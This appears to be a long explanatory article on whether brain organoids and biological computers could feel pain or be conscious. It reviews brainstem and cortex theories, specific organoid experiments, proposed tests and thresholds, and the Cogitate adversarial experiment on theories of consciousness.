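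In August 2026 the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron proposed that the cortex works out what a person is seeing or hearing and how much it matters, while the brainstem makes some of that information felt. They do not claim to have established a mechanism, according to ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026), which reproduces the Hebrew University's account.

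The argument begins with pain. A surgeon who stimulates an awake patient's visual cortex can make the patient see flashes, but stimulating the cortex almost never hurts. Ralls reports in *Where does consciousness begin?* that even in the insula, a buried fold of cortex that responds to painful stimuli, stimulation produced pain at only 8 of 313 sites (about 2.6%) in one study. Epileptic seizures rarely begin with pain, and the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield wrote that removing cortex never prevented people from feeling pain.

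Devor and Baron also rely on experiments in which their team injected a general anaesthetic into the brains of 182 rats, 828 times in total. The rats lost consciousness only when the drug reached a small part of the brainstem called the mesopontine tegmentum, where ten billionths of a litre or less worked within seconds. Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues note in *Loss-of-consciousness* (2025) that damage to this area also makes rodents relatively insensitive to the same kind of anaesthetic when it is given through the bloodstream.

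The rat experiments show that a tiny area of the brainstem can make an animal unresponsive, but both sides can explain that. If the brainstem only keeps the rest of the brain running, cutting it should have the same effect. The experiments also measured anaesthesia and sleep, not feeling. Destroying the small area alone did not put the rats in a coma, which took a somewhat larger injury of about 3 by 4 millimetres.

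Apparent feeling without a cortex would be better evidence. Children with hydranencephaly are born with most of the cortex missing, and doctors often classify them as vegetative. In 2004 the neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week at Disney World with five families who had such children. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* calls the trip a turning point in the debate. The children giggled, and others with the condition recognise familiar people and show preferences. Rats, cats and monkeys still play, groom themselves and care for their young after surgeons remove the neocortex, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Major theories of consciousness may have been focusing on the wrong part*.

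This is the strongest part of the case for the brainstem, but it relies on behaviour. A sceptic can reply that the brainstem produces laughter and grooming without any feeling, just as it controls breathing.

Those who think experience depends on the cortex also have an answer to the stimulation results. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed 4,160 stimulations deep in the brains of 164 patients with epilepsy. Only 1.4% caused pain, but the painful sites clustered in the back of the insula and the cortex next to it, which Penfield's surface electrodes could hardly reach. Pain may also depend on activity across several areas that a single electrode cannot reproduce. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, an essay sceptical of Merker, similarly argues that if consciousness depends on a widespread network, losing a small part of the cortex to injury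 will not end it.

The cortex seems to affect how much pain bothers people. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues asked hypnotised volunteers to put a hand in painfully hot water, and used suggestion to make the pain seem more or less unpleasant. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, rose and fell with the unpleasantness, while activity in the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body, did not. Sgourdou (2022), in *The Consciousness of Pain*, likewise looks for felt pain in the interaction between cortex and thalamus.

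Most researchers still think the upper brainstem enables consciousness but is not its source. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the idea that it is the source "a distinctly minority view", but accepts that the evidence does not rule it out.

On either view, a culture of cortical neurons lacks something people need to feel pain, but the views differ more about what to watch for next. *When does consciousness arise* (2026), a review that favours the brainstem, suggests that a primitive kind of feeling could begin in the third trimester of pregnancy, well before the cortex matures. If so, a laboratory that waited for its organoids to show mature cortical activity could notice too late that they might feel something.

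### A pain pathway in a dish

The closest thing to a test case is the pain-pathway assembloid that Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford published in April 2025. It consists of four human organoids, placed side by side in the order in which a pain signal travels:

1. sensory neurons like those that detect harm in the skin
2. the back part of the spinal cord, which receives their signals
3. the thalamus, which passes the signals on
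4. the somatosensory cortex

The organoids fused in about 100 days, according to BrainFacts' *This mini cellular circuit mimics human pain pathway in a petri dish* (2025). After more than six months in the laboratory, neurons in all four parts were firing in coordination without stimulation. The team then added capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers burn. Pașca told WBHM, in *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs*, that the team could see the information travelling through the assembloid.

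The team also altered a gene for a sodium channel that pain-sensing neurons use. People born without a working version of this channel cannot feel pain, and an overactive version can cause extreme pain. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the channel disrupted the coordination between the four parts, while an overactive version made their activity too synchronized. The assembloid therefore reproduces part of what goes wrong in human pain disorders.

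Pașca says that the assembloid feels nothing. He told New Atlas that laboratory animals "experience pain. Our dish-based construct doesn't." He argues that other brain centres have to process the signals before anyone feels the unpleasantness. Neuroscience News' *Lab-Grown Nerve Circuit Recreates Human Pain Pathway* also notes that the assembloid lacks the regions critical to the discomfort of pain. Bannister, a pain researcher, told The Scientist for *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* that it also lacks a descending pathway, through which the brain turns pain signals in the spinal cord up or down.

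This is a reasonable inference from anatomy. The assembloid has no brainstem, so neither side of the dispute above has much reason to think it can suffer, and its cortical part imitates the area whose activity did not track unpleasantness in Rainville's experiment. But the inference holds only while those parts are missing. Bannister would like a model that includes the descending pathway, much of which runs through the brainstem, because it would be more useful for studying pain. The assembloid also contains neurons that detect harmful chemicals, so the argument that organoids have no means of detecting harm no longer applies to all of them.

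### Which animal tests would work without a body

Researchers who study animal pain rely on behaviour that is hard to explain as a reflex. Hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells leave a poor shell more readily than a good one, as though weighing the shock against the shelter. Lame chickens eat more of a feed that contains a painkiller than healthy chickens do. Octopuses avoid a chamber where they received an irritating injection, even if they preferred that chamber before.

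The response to painkillers is the easiest of these markers to test in a dish, and laboratories already test it to develop drugs. The review *Decoding Pain* lists cultures of human pain-sensing neurons that fire more when researchers add capsaicin. In one, the local anaesthetic lidocaine and an opioid silenced the firing. But that culture was a flat layer of sensory neurons, and hardly anyone would think it suffered. Lidocaine blocks the channels that neurons need to fire, so it would quieten almost any culture of neurons.

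A more demanding version would draw on the finding that opioids can leave people aware of a pain but less bothered by it. Experimenters would train a network to avoid a signal, then add an opioid. They would look for a network that still detected the signal as well as before but stopped avoiding it, then avoided it again after a second drug blocked the opioid. But the opioid could also produce this result just by weakening the synapses that the network had used to learn.

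The machine could also let the network dose itself, by releasing a drug whenever the neurons fired in a certain pattern. But a single cell can pass this kind of test, even though we might say that a rat that passed it wanted the drug. In 1993 Larry Stein and colleagues applied dopamine to individual neurons in slices of rat brain each time the neuron fired a burst. The neurons began to burst more often, but not if the dopamine arrived regardless of their firing.

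Trade-offs are harder to reproduce in a culture. An engineer could make one firing pattern trigger both a signal the network tends to produce and one it tends to avoid, then vary the strength of each. But a crab that keeps its shell is protecting something it needs, whereas the machine feeds a culture regardless of what its neurons do. Two opposite effects on the same synapses would also produce a smooth trade-off even if nothing in the culture weighed one against the other.

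Other markers, such as limping, guarding a wound or grimacing, require a body, which a culture in a dish lacks. Browning and Veit mention two measures of long-term welfare that would not depend on behaviour: how quickly the protective ends of chromosomes shorten in glia, the brain's supporting cells, and the size of the hippocampus, if an organoid had one. In animals under prolonged stress, the chromosome ends tend to shorten faster and the hippocampus tends to shrink. Browning and Veit acknowledge that no one has yet shown that the chromosome measure reflects how an animal feels rather than the physical strain on its cells. A badly fed culture would presumably show that strain too.

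### When a network avoids a signal

Biological computers already seem to show one marker of the capacity to suffer, learned avoidance. DishBrain's cultures, for example, seemed to learn to avoid random pulses. This raises the question of whether signals that a network learns to avoid are unpleasant to it.

Learning to avoid harm might be evidence of suffering, because unpleasant feelings plausibly evolved to make animals avoid harm. When an unfamiliar animal learns to avoid something, we treat that as some evidence that it minds, and it seems arbitrary not to draw the same inference about living neurons of the same kind. But the inference is weaker than it looks even for animals, since some psychologists doubt that feelings cause behaviour at all. Rat spinal cords in Grau's experiments also learned to avoid shocks without a brain. Birch excludes spinal cords from his list, and agreeing with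 him means accepting that learned avoidance is not enough to show suffering.

On a deflationary reading, the avoidance results from changes at individual synapses. Many synapses get stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Suppose pulses make neuron A fire repeatedly until neuron B fires, which stops the pulses. A fired just before B, so the connection from A to B gets stronger. Because the pulses have stopped, A doesn't fire just after B, so the connection isn't weakened again. Next time, A sets off B sooner and the pulses end earlier. If a neuron has no effect on the pulses, A keeps firing both before and after it fires, so the strengthening and weakening of the connection largely cancel out.

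In 2017 Lana Sinapayen and colleagues showed in simulated networks that this rule alone can produce what they called learning by stimulation avoidance. Living cultures can learn in a similar setup. In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom gave rat neurons slow, regular pulses until a chosen electrode recorded the response they wanted, and then stopped. Over repeated trials, many cultures produced the response sooner. DishBrain's feedback was more complicated, so its cultures may have learned in another way, but its results don't require the pulses to have been unpleasant.

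The two readings do make different predictions if the signal's value changes. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats the pellets away from the lever and made them ill. Back at the lever, the rats pressed less. No pellets came during this test, and pressing had never made the rats ill, so they seemed to be acting on what the pellets were now worth to them.

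A laboratory could try something similar with a culture. It would first train the culture to avoid a signal. Then, outside the game, it would follow that signal with the kind of burst that came after DishBrain's hits. During the test, it would deliver neither the signal nor the burst. If the synapses had stored only which firing to produce, the culture should keep avoiding the signal as before. An immediate drop in avoidance would suggest that the culture had stored something about the signal's value, provided the extra training had not simply erased the old habit. To check for that, the laboratory could also train a second response tied to a different signal, which should survive the extra training.

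A computer program could also pass this test, so a positive result would not establish that the culture felt anything. But if tissue with a working midbrain and dopamine neurons passed, it would show all three of Browning and Veit's signs, and Birch would count it as a candidate even without this result if it had sleep-wake cycles. A positive result in a flat layer of cortical neurons would be surprising, but the most likely explanation would still be a more sophisticated kind of learning.

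## The case that present systems are too simple to need testing

Many researchers who grow organoids think all of these tests are premature. They believe present tissue lacks so much of what a brain has that they can conclude it feels nothing without testing it.

Two bodies took this position in 2021. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, found no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids made of nervous tissue, so it did not ask for specialised ethics review of ordinary organoid work. A committee of the US National Academies judged that organoids were extremely unlikely to have anything we would recognise as awareness, emotion or pain in the foreseeable future. For the time being, it gave them the same moral standing as other human nerve tissue in a dish.

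### Four meanings of "too simple"

A network could be too simple for experience because it is too small, is wrongly organised, has no body or senses, or is too immature. Different advances would remove these objections, though people often treat them as one. For example, joining two organoids makes a larger network without making its cells any older.

*Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (Kosik, 2024) uses all four. Kenneth Kosik is a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studies organoids.

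The objection that present systems are too small is weak if it rests only on neuron counts. AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) puts some organoids at several million neurons, more than a bee has. Kosik makes a better objection, arguing that the brain works through exchanges between whole areas and that a piece of tissue a few millimetres wide doesn't contain several areas.

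Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids are too small to be brains but, "more importantly, they don't have the right architecture" (*As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*). He compares them to a broom closet or a stairwell, as opposed to a skyscraper. According to Kosik, the upper layers of the human cortex, which contain much of its computing circuitry, grow from a pool of precursor cells that expanded greatly in human evolution, and organoids do not reproduce this expansion. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* adds that single organoids typically form neither layers nor long-range connections.

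Most theories of consciousness assume a well-organised brain. Kosik considers GNWT, IIT and two other families of theories. In higher-order theories, a state becomes conscious when the brain represents it to itself. In predictive processing, expectations travel down through the brain to meet signals coming up from the senses. Kosik finds it hard to see how a present organoid could satisfy any of the four, with the "dubious" exception of IIT.

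Kosik's most philosophical objection is that an organoid has never had a body. A fetal brain receives blood from a beating heart, hunger signals from the gut and feedback from its own movements, but an organoid receives none of these. Even the brain in a vat that philosophers imagine usually remembers having a body. Kosik grants that organoids fire in patterns that look ready to encode experience, with some neurons forming a stable backbone and others free to vary. But he asks whether there can be consciousness with nothing to be conscious of. He also warns against treating a firing pattern that mirrors its input as perception, since a camera would meet the same standard.

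People who believe thought depends on having a body will find the lack of one decisive, but supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) will not, because that theory doesn't require any input for experience.

One objection to testing is that the cells are immature. Kosik writes that they stop maturing early, and that organoids lack blood vessels and microglia, the brain's immune cells. As a result, the centre of an organoid often contains no living cells. He also rejects the claim that some organoids match a fetal brain at 20 weeks or later, because separate genes control the timing of different parts of development, so a small piece of tissue may have no single age.

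If nobody can assign an organoid an age, that undermines Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week rule, but it also means that nobody can reassure the public by saying that an organoid is younger than 20 weeks.

*Neural Organoids* (2026), in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, reaches a similar conclusion about sentience, rejecting three arguments that organoids might have it. The comparison with animals fails because cortical organoids have no nociceptors, do not combine information from several senses and do not behave. The appeal to theories of consciousness fails because most of them presuppose structures that organoids lack. The appeal to panpsychism fails because, even if every particle had a tiny experience, those experiences might not matter morally. The paper therefore proposes restricting research only once there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a type of organoid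 can have experiences that feel good or bad. It concludes that limits on size, complexity and blood supply will keep organoids below that threshold in the near to medium term.

Another argument against testing is that almost all positive results would be false if conscious cultures were very rare. If 1 in 100,000 cultures were conscious, a positive result from the 95% test in the earlier example would raise the chance that a culture was conscious to only about 1 in 5,300. Testing 100,000 cultures would produce about 5,000 false alarms and find, at best, one conscious culture, so a laboratory could reasonably decide not to test.

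But the low starting figure is a judgement based on the four objections, and it should rise if organoids become larger, better organised, more embodied or more mature. Recent experiments bear on each of these properties, though in most of them software did part of what news reports attributed to the tissue.

### Waves like a premature baby's

The best-known challenge to the claim that present systems are too immature comes from the San Diego organoids, whose electrical waves resembled those of premature babies. In 2019 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported ten months of recordings from cortical organoids on chips. The organoids became more active each month and developed regular waves, with faster rhythms nested inside slower ones, which later became less regular. The waves depended on chemical signalling between the neurons, so they were not an artefact of the equipment.

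To judge how far the organoids had developed, the team trained a statistical model to estimate premature babies' ages from a few features of their EEG recordings, such as how often bursts of activity occurred and how long they lasted. The training data came from 39 babies, recorded between 24 and 38 weeks after conception, and included no organoids. When the team gave the model the same features from organoids, its estimates roughly tracked the organoids' real age from about six months onwards.

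The organoids produced bursts of activity whose timing changed as they grew. The comparison with babies came from the model, which was built to estimate age and will give an estimate for any signal. If bursts change in a similar direction in both kinds of tissue, for whatever reason, the estimates will rise with the organoid's age. The features the model uses also leave out most of what makes a brain's activity complicated, including where in the brain it occurs. An electrode on a baby's scalp picks up activity from a large area of cortex through the skull, whereas an electrode under an organoid picks up activity from a few nearby cells.

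As Laureys and others warned, the resemblance between bursts in organoids and in premature babies may be a coincidence, and there is reason to suspect that the bursts differ. In 2007 Mathieu Milh and colleagues found that when premature babies moved a hand or foot, or were touched there, bursts appeared over the part of the cortex that corresponds to that limb. Some of a baby's bursts are therefore responses to its own body, and an organoid has no body to respond to.

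In the study, the organoids' activity kept changing in an orderly way for most of a year, even though they received no sensory input. This makes it harder to believe that neural activity in a dish stops developing early.

### Organoids kept for five years

Organoids can now live much longer than that. In August 2026, Paola Arlotta of Harvard and colleagues described human brain organoids they had kept alive for five years. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, gives the previous record as 694 days. The team grew 34 organoids and sequenced their RNA every six months to see which genes were active. The organoids' biological age, estimated from genetic markers, matched their time in culture.

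In an earlier version of the study, released in 2025, the researchers mixed precursor cells from old and young organoids. In the same dish, the young cells made the kinds of neuron that appear early in development. The old cells skipped these and made later kinds, which shows that they had kept some record of their age.

The statistics here estimated the age of the organoids' cells, which had aged by themselves, and no software decoded the organoids' firing. This counts against Kosik's claim that maturation is stunted, at least for individual cells. It does not show that their circuits had matured too, since skin and blood cells also carry chemical marks of their age. The result fits Kosik's other point, that the parts of a developing brain can mature at different rates.

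The result also has little bearing on the CL1, whose neurons die long before they reach the ages that make these organoids interesting.

### Three organoids and two signals

Yoshiho Ikeuchi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo has looked at organisation instead. The group's earlier study, *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, compared organoids connected by a bundle of axons with single organoids and directly fused ones. The connected organoids had more intense and complex activity than either. When the researchers inhibited the axon bundle, bursts became much rarer and the neurons fired with less coordination. Fused organoids also contain more tissue than a single one, so the way the tissue was connected seems to have mattered, as well as the amount.

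Starr describes a learning experiment that the group published in *Communications Biology* in 2026. Some chips had one organoid, some two and some three. The team waited more than two weeks for axons to connect the organoids that shared a chip. Then, every day for two weeks, they stimulated two places on each chip, 100 times each, and recorded the response elsewhere. On chips with three organoids, they stimulated two of the organoids and recorded from the third. On chips with two, they stimulated both places on the same organoid.

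The researchers used a machine-learning program to identify which place they had stimulated from each response. They had chosen places whose responses were hard to tell apart, so at first the program was right only about half the time, no better than chance. This hardly changed in networks of one or two organoids, but in networks of three the responses became easier to distinguish, and also faster, more stable and more separated in space. Networks of three that received no stimulation did not develop in the same way, so the extra two weeks of growth cannot explain the result.

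When the team chose pairs of places with poor scores, some of those scores will have been low by bad luck and would improve on a second measurement even if nothing had changed. But the team chose the places on the smaller networks in the same way, and these did not improve, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The tissue changed, and the change depended on how the researchers had connected it. But the program distinguished the two signals. The third organoid responded differently to them, but nothing in the experiment required any neuron to use the difference. There was no feedback, so no response had consequences for the tissue. The design also gave the networks of three organoids an advantage, because their signals travelled along separate routes from the start.

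The Tokyo group got a new ability from tissue grown under identical conditions just by arranging it differently. Greely's broom closet analogy doesn't capture this, because connecting three broom closets doesn't turn them into anything else. The result is a reason for caution about dismissing present systems as wrongly organised, since their organisation can improve quickly.

### How much of the Braille the organoids read

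The University of Bristol study by Liu and colleagues sounds more impressive than the Tokyo one. Press reports described organoids reading Braille, with 61% accuracy for one organoid and 83% for three. Random guessing among 26 letters would be right 3.85% of the time.

A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each raised letter ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and converted each region's signal into pulses for one of the eight electrodes under an organoid. The number, strength, length and delay of the pulses depended on how much contact the sensor had made and when. The team then counted the spikes at each electrode over half a second, and a standard classification program learned to match the eight counts to letters.

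The researchers also ran the classifier on the pulses without an organoid, and it was right 82% of the time. Almost all the information needed to name the letter was therefore already in the stimulation, which engineers had designed to preserve it. A single organoid lost some of that information, and combining three recovered it.

Each of the three organoids received the same pulses, and the software put their 24 spike counts side by side. The organoids did not work together biologically. The setup was like asking three people with poor hearing to write down the same word and then comparing their notes.

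Liu and colleagues do report one advantage for the organoids. When they corrupted half the channels with different kinds of noise, accuracy with three organoids stayed between 68% and 83%, while the classifier working directly from the pulses fell to between 55% and 67%. But the team added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded to clean signals, so the test shows that noise does less damage to three sets of readings than to one description of the pulses, not that living tissue can filter noise. The publisher's account, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing*, nevertheless gives the impression that the organoids coped better with obscured letters.

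Each organoid contained about 10,000 neurons, and Liu said that the team "did not demonstrate learning or long-term changes". The experiment is therefore consistent with the sceptic's view that present systems are too simple to need testing.

### Finding food on a grid

Learning poses a harder problem for the sceptics. Kosik thinks the evidence is statistically weak both from DishBrain and from a 2023 study in which an organoid helped software recognise Japanese vowels. Since then, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues have reported in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* that organoids have the cellular mechanisms needed for basic learning, though having them is not the same as learning a task.

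*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes the largest attempt to get flat cultures to learn a navigation task. Human neurons steered a simulated animal towards food on a six-by-six grid. At each step, a sensor gave one of three readings, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Software converted the reading into a pulse rate and sent pulses at that rate to every electrode in a central region of the chip. It then counted spikes in three outer regions. The animal turned left, went forward or turned right depending on which region's activity had risen most above its resting level. The feedback after each move was much like DishBrain's.

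The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and maximum rate of the pulses. They used 26 cultures and more than 4,000 hours of play. They kept 64 combinations for longer tests, and 12 of these produced consistent learning.

In one of the longer tests, cultures played five short games with two-minute rests between them. The team measured how often the animal's move matched the direction of the smell, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

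| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| The same recordings, with the three outer regions swapped | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Same settings, no cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Worst-scoring 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |

This design separates the tissue's contribution from the software's better than the Braille or Mario Kart experiments. The rules for turning smells into pulses and spikes into moves stayed the same throughout each run, so the software could not learn the task instead of the neurons. The signal also entered in the middle of the tissue and had to travel through it to reach the correct outer region.

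However, the neurons learned less than the top row suggests. When the researchers reinterpreted the recordings with left and right swapped but forward unchanged, about two thirds of the upward trend remained. So the cultures had mostly learned when to go forward and had learned little about steering. Most of the improvement also came in the last game.

A bigger concern is that the top row contains the runs that scored best. If thousands of people toss coins and we look only at the luckiest, their results will look like skill. Swapping the regions or removing the cells would not reveal this, because nobody picked those results for their high scores. Among the best 10%, the match rose only from 35% to 42%. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline in the worst group as unhelpful learning, but picking the unluckiest runs could produce the same decline. In their favour, they report that the learning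 recurred when they applied the chosen settings to different cultures. An independent group could settle much of this by repeating the experiment with only the 12 successful combinations, fixed in advance.

The team also found that the cultures did better than a small artificial neural network given the same amount of practice. Learning from few examples is useful in a computer but isn't evidence of feeling.

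If the result holds up, Kosik's doubt about learning becomes hard to maintain, but his conclusion would still stand because he thinks learning can occur without consciousness. The objection about bodies would also need rewording, since a body is apparently not necessary for learning, though it may still be necessary for experience. In another 2026 study, organoids learned to balance a virtual pole. According to AZoLifeSciences, Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, concluded from that study that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself" and does not need the scaffolding we usually assume.

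### When "not yet" would stop being true

Kosik's title ends with the word "yet", and others who hold this view also accept that their judgement could become outdated. Anyone who says "not yet" should publicly state a threshold, and somebody needs to watch for it. Proponents of this view have offered the following.

| Who | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|
| International Society for Stem Cell Research | Organoids that become more complex because laboratories keep them for a long time or join several together |
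| US National Academies | Significantly more complex organoids |
| Kosik | Robotic attachments in a closed loop, combined with more brain-like circuits |
| *Neural Organoids* | A non-trivial likelihood that a type of organoid can have good or bad experiences |

Laboratories have already done both things the stem cell society mentioned. Arlotta's organoids lived for five years, and the Stanford pain pathway joins four organoids. In 2025 Annie Kathuria of Johns Hopkins described a blueberry-sized assembloid that includes brainstem tissue, the part that matters most under Birch's rule. She told Undark that it was a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. The society did not specify how many years or regions would be enough, so nobody can show whether organoids have reached its threshold. The National Academies did not name a measure of complexity either.

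Kosik's threshold is easier to observe, and existing systems already meet part of it. Biological computers run in closed loops, and Liu and colleagues mention a system in which mouse neurons control a robotic hand fitted with touch sensors. Zhou and colleagues name robotic control as a possible use for their method. The remaining requirement, "more brain-like" circuitry, is a matter of degree.

*Neural Organoids* uses the threshold that matters most morally but is hardest to apply. Its abstract gives no figure for "non-trivial", and the likelihood would have to be estimated from evidence. The paper describes existing neural measures as unreliable in organoids, so the estimate would have to rest on anatomy and expert judgement. A research programme could cross the threshold without any change in its measurements.

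A threshold for each type of organoid also needs to reflect how many are grown. Kathuria's laboratory alone had about 500 to 600 organoids growing when Undark visited. If one mature organoid of some type can suffer, the others probably can too. Growing more of them doesn't change that probability, but it multiplies the harm if they can suffer, so a probability that seems trivial for one dish may matter for a product line.

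Nobody is currently responsible for monitoring how these systems change. The stem cell society exempts ordinary organoid culture from specialised review, so a project may pass only a laboratory's routine checks, which aren't meant to detect whether the tissue has become different in kind. Some researchers and ethicists want a dedicated body to monitor the field. Without one, a laboratory could still record how long it keeps its organoids, which regions it joins, whether they form layers, and whether their firing changes the input they receive. Keeping these records doesn't require a consciousness test, and each one corresponds to a reason for thinking that a test is unnecessary.

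## Can experiments decide between theories of consciousness?

The pulse test owes much of its appeal to integrated information theory (IIT), and the sequence tests grew out of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Researchers disagree about whether experiments on people can eliminate most theories of consciousness. If they can, someone could derive a test for biological computers from whichever theories remain. If they can't, a useful test has to give results that are informative to people who hold different theories.

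Few experiments have tried to decide between theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) cite a review of experiments on these theories, which found that only 7% tested more than one theory and only 15% ended up challenging a theory.

### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest attempt to improve on earlier tests, an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories designed the experiment together and fixed their predictions in advance. Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

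The 256 participants did the same task while the team recorded their brain activity in one of three ways. Functional MRI, used with 120 people, tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where the brain is active. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows when it is active. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their heads, which show both where and when the brain is active but cover only part of it.

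Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they had to spot a particular face and a particular object, so they could ignore the letters and symbols. In other blocks they had to spot a particular letter and a particular symbol instead. The pictures faced forwards, left or right, but the direction never mattered to the task.

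Everyone in this experiment could see every picture clearly, unlike the volunteers in the experiments that Lau's team criticised, so nobody could blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus. The researchers asked whether brain activity matched what people presumably experienced, such as seeing a face turned to the left for a second and a half. IIT's supporters expected to find the match at the back of the cortex, while GNWT's supporters expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to play a necessary part.

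| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry what the person sees? | Mainly at the back, and adding the front doesn't help | At the front too | The back carried category and orientation. The front carried category but little or nothing about orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front has a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted. The front had the first burst but not the second |
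| Which areas become linked? | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas and the front, briefly | The planned measure supported neither. An unplanned one found brief links to the front |

In the epilepsy patients, software could distinguish whether someone was looking at a face or an object (chance was 50%) with more than 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the cortex and about 70% from activity at the front. It could identify the direction a face was turned with about 95% accuracy from the back, but no better than chance from the front. MEG suggested that the front carried a little information about direction, but the accuracy was only 35%, against a chance level of 33%, and the signal may have leaked from the back.

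The missing second burst was the worst result for GNWT. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed a response both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A looser search found one electrode at the front, but it responded earlier than the theory's supporters had predicted.

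IIT passed the duration test because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity for as long as the picture was shown. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still on screen. The consortium considered the lack of sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex the most direct challenge to IIT. The theory's supporters think that a network's connections, as well as its activity, determine what it experiences.

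### How the two camps replied

Both camps published replies alongside the results, and neither gave up its theory. Boly, Koch and Tononi wrote that the experiment supported their overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. They also suggested that they may have predicted it at the wrong frequency. The complaint about coverage is fair, but the MEG recordings, which cover the whole head, didn't show the synchrony either. Boly, Koch and Tononi object to how the team chose the regions for that analysis.

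Dehaene emphasised the burst that did occur. For about 0.2 seconds, the front of the brain carried information about the picture's category, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task, which IIT's supporters had not predicted. To explain the missing second burst, he suggested that people had stopped thinking about each picture before it disappeared. This is easy to believe of the MEG version, which showed 1,440 pictures in a session. He also doubted that participants were ever aware of which way the pictures faced.

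His other defence is that the electrodes were too coarse. He thinks the prefrontal cortex represents a picture with a pattern spread over millions of intermingled neurons, whereas each electrode averages the activity of tens of thousands of them. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) relied on recordings from individual neurons. Researchers can use recordings from groups of prefrontal cells to identify which of 10 to 15 pictures is on the screen, even when five pictures flash by in half a second. He also cited a 2020 study by Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao, in which cells in the face areas of monkeys responded to faces that the animals were not consciously seeing. Dehaene takes this to show that visual areas can have complex activity without consciousness. If so, complex activity in a dish of cortical neurons would not be enough for consciousness either.

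Dehaene may be right about people's attention, but he had agreed beforehand that the second burst should appear. If, as he suggests, people stopped experiencing a picture while it was still on the screen, then the activity that continued at the back of the cortex outlasted the experience, and IIT's success on duration would look more like a failure. Both readings depend on how long each experience lasted, which the experiment did not measure. A separate memory test confirmed only that people had seen the pictures.

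The experiment has a more basic limitation when applied to tissue in a dish. Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the core of each theory (integrated information or a global workspace) from its supporters' proposals about where in the human brain to find it. The cores are hard to test directly, so the experiment tested the proposed locations. A supporter can respond to a bad result by changing the location and keeping the core. An organoid that resembles one patch of cortex has no front or back, so only a theory's core could be used to judge whether it is conscious. Even if Cogitate had shown that the prefrontal cortex plays no part in human consciousness, researchers could still look for a workspace made of other tissue.

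### The second Cogitate experiment and its successors

Cogitate's second experiment adds the comparison that Dehaene found missing from the first. According to the Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*, participants play a video game while clearly visible pictures appear in the background, and they are sometimes too absorbed in the game to see a picture. The researchers can compare brain activity for seen and unseen pictures without making the pictures fainter, which answers part of the criticism from Lau's team.

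As of October 2026, the consortium does not appear to have published its full test of the two theories, but *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a conference abstract from May, describes part of the work. In a third of the trials, the game stopped half a second after a picture appeared and participants said whether they had seen one. The researchers trained software on the brain activity in these trials to tell seen pictures from unseen ones, then used it to label the remaining trials, in which participants did not have to report anything. They identified two stages of processing. The method may help to separate seeing a picture from reporting it, but the labels for the trials without reports still depend on what participants said in the others.

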